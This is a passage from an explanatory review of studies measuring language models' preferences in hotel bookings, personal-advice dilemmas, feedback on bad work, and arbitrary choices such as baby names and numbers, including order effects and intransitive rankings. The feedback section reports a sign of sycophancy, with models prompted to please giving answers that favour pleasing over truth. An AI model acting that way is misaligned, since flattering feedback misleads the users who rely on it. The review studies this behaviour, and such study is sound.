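Answering with a single letter also leaves a model no room for written reasoning. Buchanan and Foster compare such answers to people's fast, intuitive judgements and leave open whether the same preferences would hold after longer deliberation. The hotel results suggest that the dollar amounts often change with reasoning, which cut the value Phi-4 Mini placed on a review point from $1,020 to $147. In the jam study, however, reasoning didn't reduce the effect of the cues on any of four Qwen models, and it increased the effect on two. An agent that compares hotels in writing before it books may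 therefore weigh them quite differently from the same model answering with one letter.

### A preference or a guess about the buyer

Suppose a model choosing between hundreds of pairs of hotel rooms pays $100 more for each extra star. It might value stars that much whoever the buyer is, or it might be estimating what a typical traveller wants. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens and colleagues make a similar distinction between an agent's initial preferences and its picture of the user's. If the prompt doesn't describe the traveller, the model's bookings can't show which explanation is right.

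Some of the Hong Kong results look like guesses about what the user wants. For a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro always took the cheaper room. For a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the value it placed on club access, which covers breakfast and cocktails, rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. The second figure is implausibly large because the value is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, which had fallen almost to zero. Ignoring the price is reasonable when the company pays and wants its employee comfortable. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, the three models' values for club access were six to ten times as high as before. The high value placed on free cancellation also makes sense as a guess, because someone booking for a stranger doesn't know how firm the stranger's plans are.

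Other results are hard to explain this way. Mentioning a value-conscious client made all six models in the New York test willing to pay more for a better review score. Perhaps the word "value" was interpreted as quality, or perhaps mentioning any client would have had the same effect, but Kireyev didn't test a client with no description. In Hong Kong, including one example of the user choosing a clearly cheaper room raised GPT-4o's willingness to pay for five of the six features. If GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions are estimating the same typical traveller, at least two of them are far off, since their figures range from $107 to $500.

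An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the model the same rooms under two prompts. One would ask it to book for a user it knows nothing about, and the other would ask it to predict what most guests would choose. The researcher would then add to both prompts a survey result that guests typically pay $10 for an extra star. If the model's bookings are guesses about typical guests, both the bookings and the predictions should move towards $10. If the bookings come from a fixed weight, only the predictions should move.

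Presenting the same rooms in different layouts would show how much of any change in the model's choices is noise, since layout carries no information about the buyer. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) uses a similar design, estimating the value of an hour's flight time under all 64 combinations of six formatting changes.

A model could also adjust only partway to the value a user states. A further version of the experiment could measure this by having the user say that a star is worth $25 to them. If a model with a default of $100 then books as though a star were worth $60, it has moved $40 of the $75 it should have, and its user would still pay up to $35 too much for each extra star.

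## Advice and feedback in personal life

Researchers study personal dilemmas by labeling each option with the values it reflects and counting how often a model chooses each value. They do this because personal dilemmas have no common unit for measuring trade-offs. A researcher with enough hotel bookings can calculate how many dollars a model gives up for an extra star, but someone deciding whether to confront a friend can't say how much honesty the friendship is worth.

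In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) did this with 1,360 dilemmas written by GPT-4. Each began with an ordinary action from an existing collection of social norms, such as eating food you don't like. GPT-4 turned the action into a situation with two choices. In this example, a friend has put a lot of effort into a dinner you dislike, and you can eat it or not. GPT-4 then described what might go wrong after each choice and listed the people affected and the values at stake for them, including care if you eat the dinner and honesty if you refuse it.

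The dilemmas cover 17 topics and 301 values. When a model picks an action, all the values linked to that action count as selected, and all the values linked to the other action count as neglected. A value's score is the number of times it was selected minus the number of times it was neglected, adjusted for how often it comes up. All six models in the study favoured self-expression over survival, which covers economic and physical security. They differed on truthfulness, where GPT-4 Turbo scored +9.4% and Mixtral 8x7B scored −9.7%.

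In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) note a weakness in this way of counting. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. Disclosure is linked to six values, including honesty, courage and love, while keeping quiet is linked to three, including privacy. A model that chooses disclosure is counted as favoring all six values equally, even if only honesty affected its choice.

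Chiu and colleagues didn't ask people to answer the dilemmas. To check that the dilemmas were realistic, they took 30 posts from a Reddit forum, found the three dilemmas most similar to each, and judged about half of these to be a good match.

Later studies changed parts of the method. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses options that combine several acts and compares a model's choices with its preferences on each act alone. Another team replaced the generated dilemmas with real ones and gave each option a single value.

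### Growth and connection on Reddit

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums: one on careers, one on friendship, one focused on men and one focused on women. In each post, the writer is torn between two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o read each post, along with a list of costs and benefits, and named the main value behind each option, which in this example was fulfilment for the city and stability for the town. Two of the researchers checked 800 of the labels and accepted 92%.

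GPT-4o produced 2,288 different values. An algorithm grouped those with similar meanings, and GPT-4o named the groups. Repeating this reduced the list to 175 values, then 33, then four. For example, "perseverance in love" became part of "loyalty in relationship", then "commitment", and finally Benevolence & Connection. The other three broad values are Exploration & Growth, Achievement & Impact, and Security & Stability.

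GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option for each post at temperature 0, answering only "Option 1" or "Option 2". A value's overall win rate is the average of its win rates against the other three, where R(i, j) is the win rate of value i in dilemmas between i and j:

R(i) = (R(i, j) + R(i, k) + R(i, l)) ÷ 3

Chen and colleagues show the overall win rates in charts and list the differences between them. Since one value wins every comparison, the four win rates must average 50%, so the differences are enough to recover them. For GPT-4o, Benevolence & Connection was 7.5, 8.0 and 12.5 points behind the other three values, which puts it at

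50 − (7.5 + 8.0 + 12.5) ÷ 4 = 43%

The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration & Growth | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Achievement & Impact | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Security & Stability | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| Benevolence & Connection | 43% | 41% | 38% |

In all three models, Benevolence & Connection (care) won significantly less often than each of the other values. Growth had the highest win rate, but its lead over achievement wasn't significant in any model. The evidence is therefore stronger for the part of the paper's title about care losing than for the part about growth coming first. Care still won about two in five comparisons, so the models lean against it only moderately.

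About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. The other 7.5%, about 430 posts per model, are too few to explain the largest gaps, but they could contribute to the smallest ones if, for example, writers tend to name the more adventurous option first.

The size of the lean varied a lot between forums. The next table gives growth's lead over connection in percentage points.

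| Forum | Posts | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 484 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| Careers | 1,760 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| Men | 389 | 16.2 | 14.1 (not significant) | 19.0 |
| Women | 3,095 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 13.0 |

Growth's lead over security depended even more on the forum. Growth led by 13 to 18 points on the careers forum, but the two values were within two points of each other in every model on the women's forum, which supplied more than half the posts. The same model's advice would therefore lean quite differently for a woman asking about a relationship than for a man asking about a job offer.

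The friendship figures are the largest, but they are less certain than they look. Each rival value counts for a third of the overall win rate, however few posts it appears in, so a handful of friendship posts about achievement can affect the result as much as hundreds about security. GPT-4o's 28-point gap between growth and security on the friendship forum was barely significant, while a 13-point gap on the careers forum was clearly significant.

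### Why a win rate isn't a weight

Chen and colleagues interpret the win rates as the models' value preferences. This would be reasonable if the growth and connection options were equally good on average, apart from the values attached to them, but nobody assigned the values to the options at random. People tend to ask strangers about a friendship after something has gone wrong, so preserving the connection may often mean staying close to someone who lies or doesn't repay loans. A model could advise ending most of these friendships and still give friendship a lot of weight.

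Labels can also contain a judgement about which option is better. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reuses 358 of the GPT-4 dilemmas, with one main value per option. The researchers had to drop the value "dishonesty" because most models never chose it. That label marks the worse option, so the result is weak evidence that these models weigh dishonesty against other values and find it slightly less important each time.

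Growth can have a high win rate even if the model gives it no extra weight. Suppose 100 posts each describe a choice between growth and connection, with the amount of each at stake scored from 1 to 4. The model gives a point of either equal weight and picks the option with more points.

| Posts | Growth at stake | Connection at stake | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 1 | Growth |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | Growth |
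| 20 | 2 | 3 | Connection |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | Connection |

Growth wins 70% of the time because more was at stake for growth in 70 of the 100 posts. A model that favoured connection, counting each point of it 1.4 times, would make the same choices, since in the second row 3 points of growth still outweigh 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 points of connection. Growth's win rate would drop to 40% only once the weight on connection passed 1.5.

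The agreement between the three models doesn't show that they favour growth themselves, because they all read the same posts, and posts that made growth look attractive would sway all three. The differences between models are more informative, since the posts can't explain why connection won 43% of the time with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. However, GPT-4o might only be choosing less consistently, which would pull its win rates towards 50%.

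A better test would vary the stakes in a post while keeping the values the same. For example, a friend might forget a birthday in one version and steal in another. Researchers could then look for the point at which the model switches from advising the poster to stay to advising them to leave, just as Cedro and colleagues looked for the payment at which a model accepts an hour's wait.

### What people's answers to such dilemmas show

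Human choices on the same posts would also help interpret the models' lean, but Chen and colleagues did not collect them. If people also picked the connection option about 40% of the time, the lean would look like a sensible response to the posts. Chen and colleagues worry that a lean shared by several models could narrow the range of advice people receive. This concern fits the finding in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) that ten values make up 82% of the values models mention when judging dilemmas, compared with 35% for people.

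The Reddit posts come from a larger collection of over 100,000 dilemmas from Reddit and a survey of Americans, which Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*. A GPT model picked out posts with exactly two options and wrote three benefits and three costs for each option. The researchers then scored these reasons on 207 attributes from earlier research on decisions and values, such as safety, money and tradition.

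They also gave some of the dilemmas to people. In one experiment, participants each rated their preferences in eight dilemmas that set family closeness against financial prudence. In another, the dilemmas set marital fulfilment against money. The aim was to predict each person's ratings, so the results don't include a human win rate for family or money. The family dilemmas also came from a general advice forum that Chen and colleagues left out.

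The predictions used a weighted sum of attributes, like the one for hotel rooms, with separate weights for each person. In the family experiment, they explained on average 24% of the variation in a person's ratings. Random attributes explained 14%, because with only eight ratings per person almost any set of weights will fit to some extent. The real attributes added about ten percentage points.

Bhatia and colleagues also predicted people's ratings of one dilemma from their ratings of similar ones. These predictions explained 14% of the variation between people in the family experiment and 17% in the marriage experiment, while age and gender explained less than 2%. People seem to carry some leanings from one dilemma to the next, which an assistant couldn't guess from a user's age and gender. But most of the variation remains unexplained, so someone who chooses family over money once may well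 choose money the next time.

In two further experiments, participants wrote down their thoughts about a dilemma and marked each one as a point for or against an option. The balance of these points explained 42% of the variation in their preferences in one experiment and 32% in the other. It's not surprising that people's reasons predict their choices, but the result is a reminder that people respond to the details of a case, which a ranking of four broad values leaves out.

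Most of these decisions also matter more than choosing a flight or a fruit basket. Bhatia and colleagues describe them as difficult and typically high-stakes, since people rarely ask Reddit about minor choices. A model that favours growth when someone is thinking of leaving a job won't necessarily favour it when they are choosing an evening class.

### One-word choices and full replies

The models in the Reddit study could answer only "Option 1" or "Option 2". Someone who asks a chatbot whether to drop a friend usually gets several paragraphs, which may include a suggestion to talk to the friend first. If full replies reflect different values from these two-option choices, the win rates are a poor guide to the advice people receive.

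Nair and Wang compared the two formats using the GPT-4 dilemmas. They tested ten small open models, all versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo before and after alignment (the training that adapts a model to instructions or preferences).

For the short answers, the model gave only its chosen action. To handle the problem of Emma's six values, the researchers scored the values with TrueSkill, a rating system for players in team games. Each action is treated as a team, with its values as the players. When an action wins, the ratings of its values go up. Over many dilemmas, the system can distinguish a value that helps its action win from one that is often on the winning side by chance.

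For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. A value's score depends on how early it first appears. If honesty first appears in argument 2 of 10 in one reply and argument 6 of 10 in another, its average position is

(2/10 + 6/10) ÷ 2 = 0.4

The researchers reversed the sign so that a higher score means an earlier appearance. They then calculated the correlation between the short-answer and long-answer scores across the values.

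The correlations were weak. They were generally higher after alignment but still modest, and were particularly low for Mistral and OLMo. Among the long answers, scores from lists of 5 arguments matched those from longer lists less well than scores from lists of 10 and 20 matched each other. The order of priorities a user sees might therefore depend on whether they ask for a brief or a thorough answer.

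Some of the mismatch probably comes from noise. When two measurements are unreliable, the correlation between them falls even if they measure the same thing:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

A measurement's reliability is how well it correlates with a repeat of itself. If the short answers had a reliability of 0.8 and the long ones 0.5, a perfect match in the underlying preferences would produce a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63. Nair and Wang repeated the long answers with some randomness and found that OLMo's scores were inconsistent from one run to the next. For that model, the weak match between short and long answers may mean that neither format measured a stable preference.

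An argument's position in a reply is also an imperfect sign of what the model would recommend. In one reply about a friend's behaviour, a Qwen model raised the case for forgiveness and avoiding confrontation, then added that this could erode respect and trust. The passage would count as an appearance of the value "avoidance of conflict", even though it ends up arguing against it.

The comparison gives good reason to doubt that a model's one-word choices predict what it says in longer replies, but it doesn't show which values models favor in ordinary advice. The models tested were much smaller than the main commercial assistants, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and few people ask a chatbot for exactly ten arguments in order of preference. A more direct test would collect normal replies to the Reddit posts and have people judge which option, if any, each reply recommends.

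### Telling a friend the truth about a cake

Feedback involves a similar conflict on a smaller scale. A friend who has baked a terrible cake asks how it tasted, and the honest answer will hurt. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this situation and similar ones involving things such as poems and presentations. The prompt gave the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chose what to say from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

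Changing the number of stars changes how far a kind answer departs from the truth. Praise for a five-star cake is true and kind, while the same praise for a one-star cake is kind but untrue. This variation in stakes, which the Reddit posts lack, allows researchers to estimate the weight given to each value instead of counting how often each one is chosen over the other.

The estimates rely on a formula that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020 to explain how people speak politely. It assumes that a speaker scores each possible answer as follows:

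utility = a × informativeness + b × kindness + c × self-presentation

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating. Kindness is the average rating the listener will infer. Self-presentation is higher when the answer gives the listener the intended impression of the speaker's priorities. A separate number, φ, describes that impression and ranges from 0, for someone who only wants to be kind, to 1, for someone who only wants to be informative. As in the hotel studies, the speaker is more likely to give answers with higher utility.

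This invented example is for a one-star cake and leaves out self-presentation. The last three columns show the utility under different weights on informativeness and kindness.

| Answer | Chance the listener infers one star | Average rating inferred | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.06** | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 25% | 2.5 | −0.61 | **0.56** | 1.72 |
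| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.96 | −2.69 | 0.18 | **3.05** |

With equal weights, "terrible" scores 0.5 × ln(0.80) + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.49, slightly less than "not amazing". The vague answer scores higher because it spares the listener's feelings without completely hiding the truth. Similarly, people in the 2020 study who wanted to be both informative and kind used more indirect phrases like this for bad work.

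To fit the formula, Murthy and colleagues counted how often each model chose each answer at each star rating. They then estimated the weights and the value of φ that would make those counts most probable. They also needed to know what the phrases meant to each model, so they asked it separately, for each rating, whether the speaker thought the cake was "not amazing", and so on.

The human figures come from the 2020 study, in which participants were told to be informative, kind, or both. The fitted φ was 0.49 for the informative group, 0.37 for the kind group and 0.36 for the group told to be both. So even people who were trying to be informative wanted to appear about as concerned with being kind as with being informative. Every participant was given a goal, so the study has no human baseline without instructions, and it can't be used to tell whether a model with no instructions is blunter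 than a person would be.

### How goals, reasoning and training change the balance

Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no, low and medium reasoning. When the models had no stated goal, φ was about 0.2 higher with reasoning than without it, which means their answers projected more concern for information. φ did not differ significantly between low and medium reasoning.

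This may not be an effect of reasoning alone, because the models also differed in other ways. The study compared GPT-4o with o4-mini for OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash for Google. The three weights themselves also didn't change significantly in the newer Google model, so the pattern wasn't the same in every family.

Instructions had a clearer effect. φ rose well above the human figure for the same goal when the prompt told models to be informative, and fell sharply in all three families when it told them to make someone feel good. People shifted less and kept more of a balance whichever goal they had. A user who asks for "honest feedback" may therefore get harsher comments than a friend would give, and one who asks for encouragement may get very little criticism.

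The make-them-feel-good prompt raised the weight on self-presentation, but the weights on informativeness and kindness were both low. Murthy and colleagues suggest this combination is a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. On this reading, the answers do more to make the speaker seem kind than to make the listener feel better. The interpretation is plausible but untested, since they didn't apply the formula to models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

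In an earlier study, Chiu and colleagues had less success steering GPT-4 Turbo on privacy dilemmas with system prompts, which are instructions that apply to a whole conversation. The model moved towards privacy whether the prompt favoured privacy or openness. Its initial score on these dilemmas came from only about 14 selected values, so the result could easily be due to chance. The instructions about feedback were also easier to apply, because "make someone feel good" points to a particular answer about a cake, while "value transparency" may not settle what to tell a friend about a colleague's illness.

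Finally, Murthy and colleagues tracked how the weights changed during preference training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately on two datasets of rated answers. UltraFeedback is a synthetic dataset that emphasises following instructions and being truthful. In the other, from Anthropic, people rated answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used two training methods for each combination of model and dataset, for eight training runs in total.

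The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on informativeness, and Anthropic's ratings generally led to more weight on kindness, as one would expect from their contents. But the choice of starting model mattered more. Qwen gave more weight to informativeness than Llama throughout, and this difference remained even when both were trained on the same ratings.

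The researchers suggest that this lasting difference may come from pretraining. It could also come from a later stage, because the developers of both starting models had already trained them to follow instructions. Repeating the experiment with the versions released before instruction training would help show which stage is responsible. A developer who wants gentler or franker feedback would then know whether to change the ratings or start with a different model.

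## Baby names, numbers and city names

Blumer and colleagues chose tasks that involve picking between two baby names, two numbers or two invented cities because neither option is better, so any regularity in the answers has to come from the model or the question's wording. Hardly anyone is worse off whichever option is picked, and the choice doesn't involve the conflict that arises when someone asks about a bad cake and can lose out from either a blunt or a flattering answer.

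### Two hundred pairs and fifty questions

The researchers drew 200 random numbers between 0 and 999. They took the 100 most common female and 100 most common male first names from the 2020 US census, which covers people of all ages. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 fictional city names and dropped a duplicate.

They then arranged each set in a random circle and paired neighbours, so that every option appeared in two pairs. Each model saw every pair in both orders, under 50 wordings of the question:

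200 pairs × 2 orders × 50 wordings = 20,000 comparisons

A model wrote the wordings by paraphrasing "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Five smaller, cheaper models compared the numbers and names, and four of them also compared the cities. They had to reply with only the chosen option. All ran at temperature 1, but win rates barely changed for the three models also tested at lower temperatures.

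The prompt is a question about which name the model prefers, with no mention of a baby or a user. The same model may therefore give expectant parents different answers.

### Which options win

The table gives win rates in pairs where the two options differ on the feature.

| Option | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
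| Prime number | 64% | 60% | 62% | 73% | 72% |
| Name more common among babies born in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1980 | 54% | 50% | 51% | 44% | 52% |
| Name more common among babies born in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
| Name more common in the whole population | 52% | 49% | 51% | 45% | 50% |
| Name starting with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
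| Name with more "soft" letters | 60% | 59% | 53% | 62% | 60% |

All five models favoured names typical of young children over names typical of people in their sixties. How common a name is in the whole population made no difference, so the models weren't simply picking the more familiar name.

The most lopsided result was for names with a larger share of the letters Q, X and V, which won 97% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 94% with GPT-5 Mini. But only about 12 of the 200 pairs differed on this feature, and each name appears in two pairs, so the result may depend on about half a dozen names.

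### Separating a first letter from a fashion

Olivia begins with a vowel, consists mostly of vowels, contains a V and was popular in 2020. If a model picks Olivia over Linda, the win counts towards all four features. Blumer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate what each feature contributes. The regression gives each feature a coefficient, like the weights in the hotel studies.

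An invented example shows how this separates two features that often occur together. Suppose 100 pairs each set a vowel name against a consonant name. In 80 pairs the vowel name is also the more recent one, and it wins 80% of the time. In the other 20 it is the older one, and it wins 55% of the time. Its overall win rate is

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 55% = 75%

The regression uses the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The two coefficients add together when the vowel name is more recent and offset each other when it is older.

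vowel + recent = ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 1.4

vowel − recent = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Adding the two lines and halving the result gives a coefficient of 0.8 for the vowel, which leaves 0.6 for being recent. The vowel name's chance of beating a name that is the same in every other respect is then

e^0.8 ÷ (1 + e^0.8) = 2.23 ÷ 3.23 ≈ 69%

So 6 points of the vowel name's 25-point advantage came from its being more recent.

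The study's 29 features didn't include whether a name is male or female, so the regression couldn't separate the effect of gender from the effects of the features it did include. Sidhu and Pexman (2015) found in *What's in a Name?* that the share of soft sounds in a first name is related to gender, so a model that favoured female names might appear to favour soft sounds. There is some evidence against this explanation. Male names more often end in a consonant, so a preference for female names should also favour names ending in a vowel, but those names had a clear advantage only with GPT-5 Mini.

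Blumer and colleagues also checked the regression on new pairs that differed in one feature and were otherwise as alike as possible. Its predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points for numbers and 8 for names. However, multiples of 10 won 81% to 85% of these matched pairs, compared with 37% to 52% of pairs in the main experiment. Related features may explain some of the gap, since multiples of 10 are always even and almost all the models' other leanings were towards odd numbers, primes and numbers with higher digit sums. The researchers don't explain the reversal, so it's unclear whether the models favour round numbers.

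### What an arbitrary ranking would produce

If a model ranked all 200 names in a fixed order unrelated to spelling or birth year, some features would still seem to matter, because the top names would share some by chance. To see how large this chance effect can be, Blumer and colleagues put the options in random order, let the higher-ranked option win every pair, and calculated the same win rates. They show three of these rankings beside the models' results and ran another 25,000 as a fuller test.

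One arbitrary ranking gave names with softer letters a win rate of 58%, within the real models' range of 53% to 62%. Another gave palindromes, such as 747, a win rate of only 32%. The paper marks both results as statistically significant, along with four others from the arbitrary rankings of names and numbers.

Those marks probably overstate the problem. The paper says it corrects for 183 tests, so a result should count only if chance would produce it less than once in about 3,600 tries. Chance would produce a 58% win rate over 200 pairs much more often than that. By a rough calculation from the design, a feature that applied to every pair would have a win rate between 42% and 58% in 19 out of 20 arbitrary rankings, and the range is wider for features that apply to fewer pairs. The marks on the arbitrary rankings therefore seem to come from a more lenient test.

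The preferences for larger numbers and recent names are well outside this range. The preference for soft letters, which gave the paper its title, is at the edge of it. But the models also chose invented cities with soft letters 57% to 61% of the time. Since the city names are a different set of words, the preference is probably real, though small.

### How the question changes the answer

The 50 wordings were meant to be equivalent, but some made preferences appear or disappear. When asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the name that came first in the alphabet, which is a reasonable reading of the question. The unusual results from "Please identify your preferred option" are harder to explain. In general, commands produced a bias towards the option listed first, and words about deciding or judging produced stronger preferences than words about feelings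 or taste.

Some paraphrases also change meaning when the options are numbers. Most people would take a question about which number has "a greater intrinsic value" as a request for the larger one. Three other paraphrases are about which number scores higher, which one the model holds in higher regard, and which one it gives a higher value. But these four wordings can't explain the whole preference for larger numbers. If the larger number won every time under them and 75% of the time overall, it would still win 73% of the time under the other 46.

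Models also differ in how much the wording matters. Wording accounted for about 20% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices between numbers, but for Gemini 3 Flash its effect on choices of numbers and names was too small to distinguish from noise.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested larger changes of wording. They gave four models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. Then they placed each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their score multiplies the share of direct answers that give the model's top choice by the share of reworded answers that give the same choice. For Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, the scores for a butterfly and a number were

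monarch: 1.00 × 0.93 = 0.93

42: 0.73 × 0.13 ≈ 0.09

On average, 53% of the requests had one answer that dominated the direct runs, but only 13% had a dominant answer that also persisted after the rewording. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had dominant answers more often than the two small open models, but most of theirs didn't persist either. Some of these changes may be sensible, because a situation can give the model a reason to choose something else.

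Vo and colleagues also traced the favourites through Olmo's training, since its developers published the model at each stage. After pretraining, Olmo had favourites that survived rewording for 10% of requests, which rose to only 13% by the end of training. Favourites that depended on the wording rose from 8% to 39% of requests. For this model, pretraining seems to produce most of the stable favourites, and later training mainly adds ones that depend on the wording.

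The number a model chooses also depends on how the question is asked. Models that compare two numbers usually pick the larger one. When asked for any number, Olmo usually answered 42, a small number that is well known in popular culture, though Olmo wasn't among the models that compared pairs.

### The name that comes first

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name in the list 82% of the time, at every temperature tested. The other four models chose it between 51% and 57% of the time.

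This order effect is larger than any of Claude Haiku's preferences between names. If the first name wins 82% of the time, then moving a name from second place to first raises its chance of winning by

2 × 82 − 100 = 64 percentage points

Claude Haiku chose names that start with a vowel in 60% of comparisons across both orders. If order affects these pairs as much as the rest, the model chooses such a name 92% of the time when it comes first and 28% when it comes second. It would probably pick whichever name a parent lists first, whether the parent asks about "Emma or Nora" or "Nora or Emma".

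The order effect also limits how strong Claude Haiku's other preferences can look. Even a name that always won when listed first would win only 36% of the time when listed second, an average of 68%. This limit may partly explain Claude Haiku's weaker preferences for vowels and recent names.

The effect of order varies with the model and the type of choice. Claude Haiku chose the first number 63% of the time and the first city 51% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini chose the second city 61% of the time. In Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a self-published audit from May 2026, 42 models chose between pairs of ordinary words and picked the first one 67.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 instead picked the second word 65% of the time. The audit also found that how common a word is in English explained only about 5% of the variation in which word the models picked.

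### Listing options before choosing one

People often ask a model to list ideas and then pick the best one. The city names show how these two steps can interact. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed its names one theme at a time, for example writing Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell in a row. Another model sorted the list into 19 themes, and Blumer and colleagues compared how often cities from each theme won.

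Cities from mythology, the ancient world and the video game *The Sims 4* did well under almost every wording, while cities based on medieval trades or chess did badly. The differences between themes were larger than when the researchers assigned cities to themes at random, and other models found similar themes after the list was shuffled.

Blumer and colleagues call this a spillover from listing to choosing. The list does determine which names the model can choose from, but each comparison showed the models only two names, without the list, so the same names written by a person should have produced the same choices. The models may simply prefer names that sound like cities. The list includes Rome and Athens, despite the request for fictional cities, while the trades theme includes Cooper's Barrel and Potter's Wheel. Or the models may prefer shorter names, since longer city names won only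 39% to 43% of the time.

All four models judged the list from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the study can't show whether a model favours themes from its own lists. Having each model write a list and then judge all the lists would test this. The question may matter more for newer models, which sometimes divide a list of 50 into five themes of ten without being asked.

### What people like

The study tested no people, so comparing the models with humans requires other data. This is easiest for recent names, because birth records show what parents chose. The models prefer names that were more common in 2020, which matches recent parents' choices.

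It is less clear how closely the models match those parents. Suppose that in 2020 parents gave one name to 9,000 babies and another to 1,000. A model that reproduced their choices between the two would pick the more popular name 90% of the time. The models' win rates of 65% to 75% are averages over pairs with unknown gaps in popularity. If the gaps were usually this large, the models would lean towards recent names less than parents do. Matching parents' overall choices, even perfectly, also wouldn't help a parent who wants to name a child after a grandmother born in 1960.

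The evidence on soft sounds is more indirect. In the bouba–kiki effect, people tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with a round shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. In *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) played recordings of the two words to 917 speakers of 25 languages. An estimated 72% matched both words as expected, ranging from 36% of Romanian speakers to all the Swedish speakers. One possible cause is that "bouba" is a smooth, continuous sound made with rounded lips, while the k's in "kiki" interrupt the voice. The shapes of the letters may contribute, but speakers of languages that don't use the Roman alphabet also showed the effect.

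Real names produce the effect too. Sidhu and Pexman asked 53 students whether a name better suited a round cartoon alien or a jagged one. According to their regression, students had about a 35% chance of choosing the round alien for a male name with sharp sounds such as k and t, and about a 63% chance for one with soft sounds such as b and m.

These experiments measure which shape a sound fits, not whether people like the sound. In studies that did measure liking, it often depended on what the name was for. In studies that Sidhu and Pexman review, people preferred sharp-sounding brand names for knives, but would pay more for ice cream whose name had a vowel that suggests richness. *The phoenix of phonaesthetics* (2025), a review of research on the beauty of speech, adds that familiarity affects which sounds people find beautiful. People could still like soft names in general, but according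 to *Phonemic composition influences words’ aesthetic appeal and memorability* (2025), there are few systematic studies of how appealing individual sounds are.

None of this research covers the models' preferences for names that start with a vowel, once popularity is accounted for, or for one theme of invented cities over another. It also doesn't show whether people prefer larger numbers or primes. A survey of favourite numbers wouldn't settle that, because people can name any number they like, and someone whose favourite is 7 may have no preference between 412 and 873. Giving people the same 200 pairs as the models, with several of the same wordings, would test this directly. It would also show whether people, like Gemini 2.5 Flash, switch to alphabetical order when asked which name they would "put first".

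## Whether a model has one ranking or several

When a question asks which of two names it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses by alphabetical order, but under most other wordings it chooses on some other basis. Three explanations could account for such shifts. The model may have one ranking of the options and apply it with some randomness. It may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Or it may have no ranking at all, because its choices between pairs of options don't produce a consistent order. As with "preference", having a ranking means only that the model chooses as if it used one.

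If a model has one noisy ranking, someone who wants its best suggestion can ask several times and take the most common answer. But if it has no overall order, the "best" option may depend on which comparisons they happen to ask for.

### How consistent rankings produce a circle

Suppose a model compares three jokes, A, B and C, two at a time and picks the funnier one. For each comparison it draws one of three equally likely rankings, ABC, BCA or CAB. Joke A is above B in the first and third rankings, so A beats B two times in three. Similarly, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. The model's overall preferences therefore form a cycle, which makes them intransitive, even though each ranking is consistent. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections.

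A single scale of funniness can't produce this circle with ordinary noise, meaning a random amount added to each joke's score and drawn in the same way for every joke. With such noise, the joke with the higher score wins more than half the time. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must have the highest score and C the lowest. A should then beat C more than half the time, but here it does so only a third of the time. More noise would move A's share closer to 50% but never below it.

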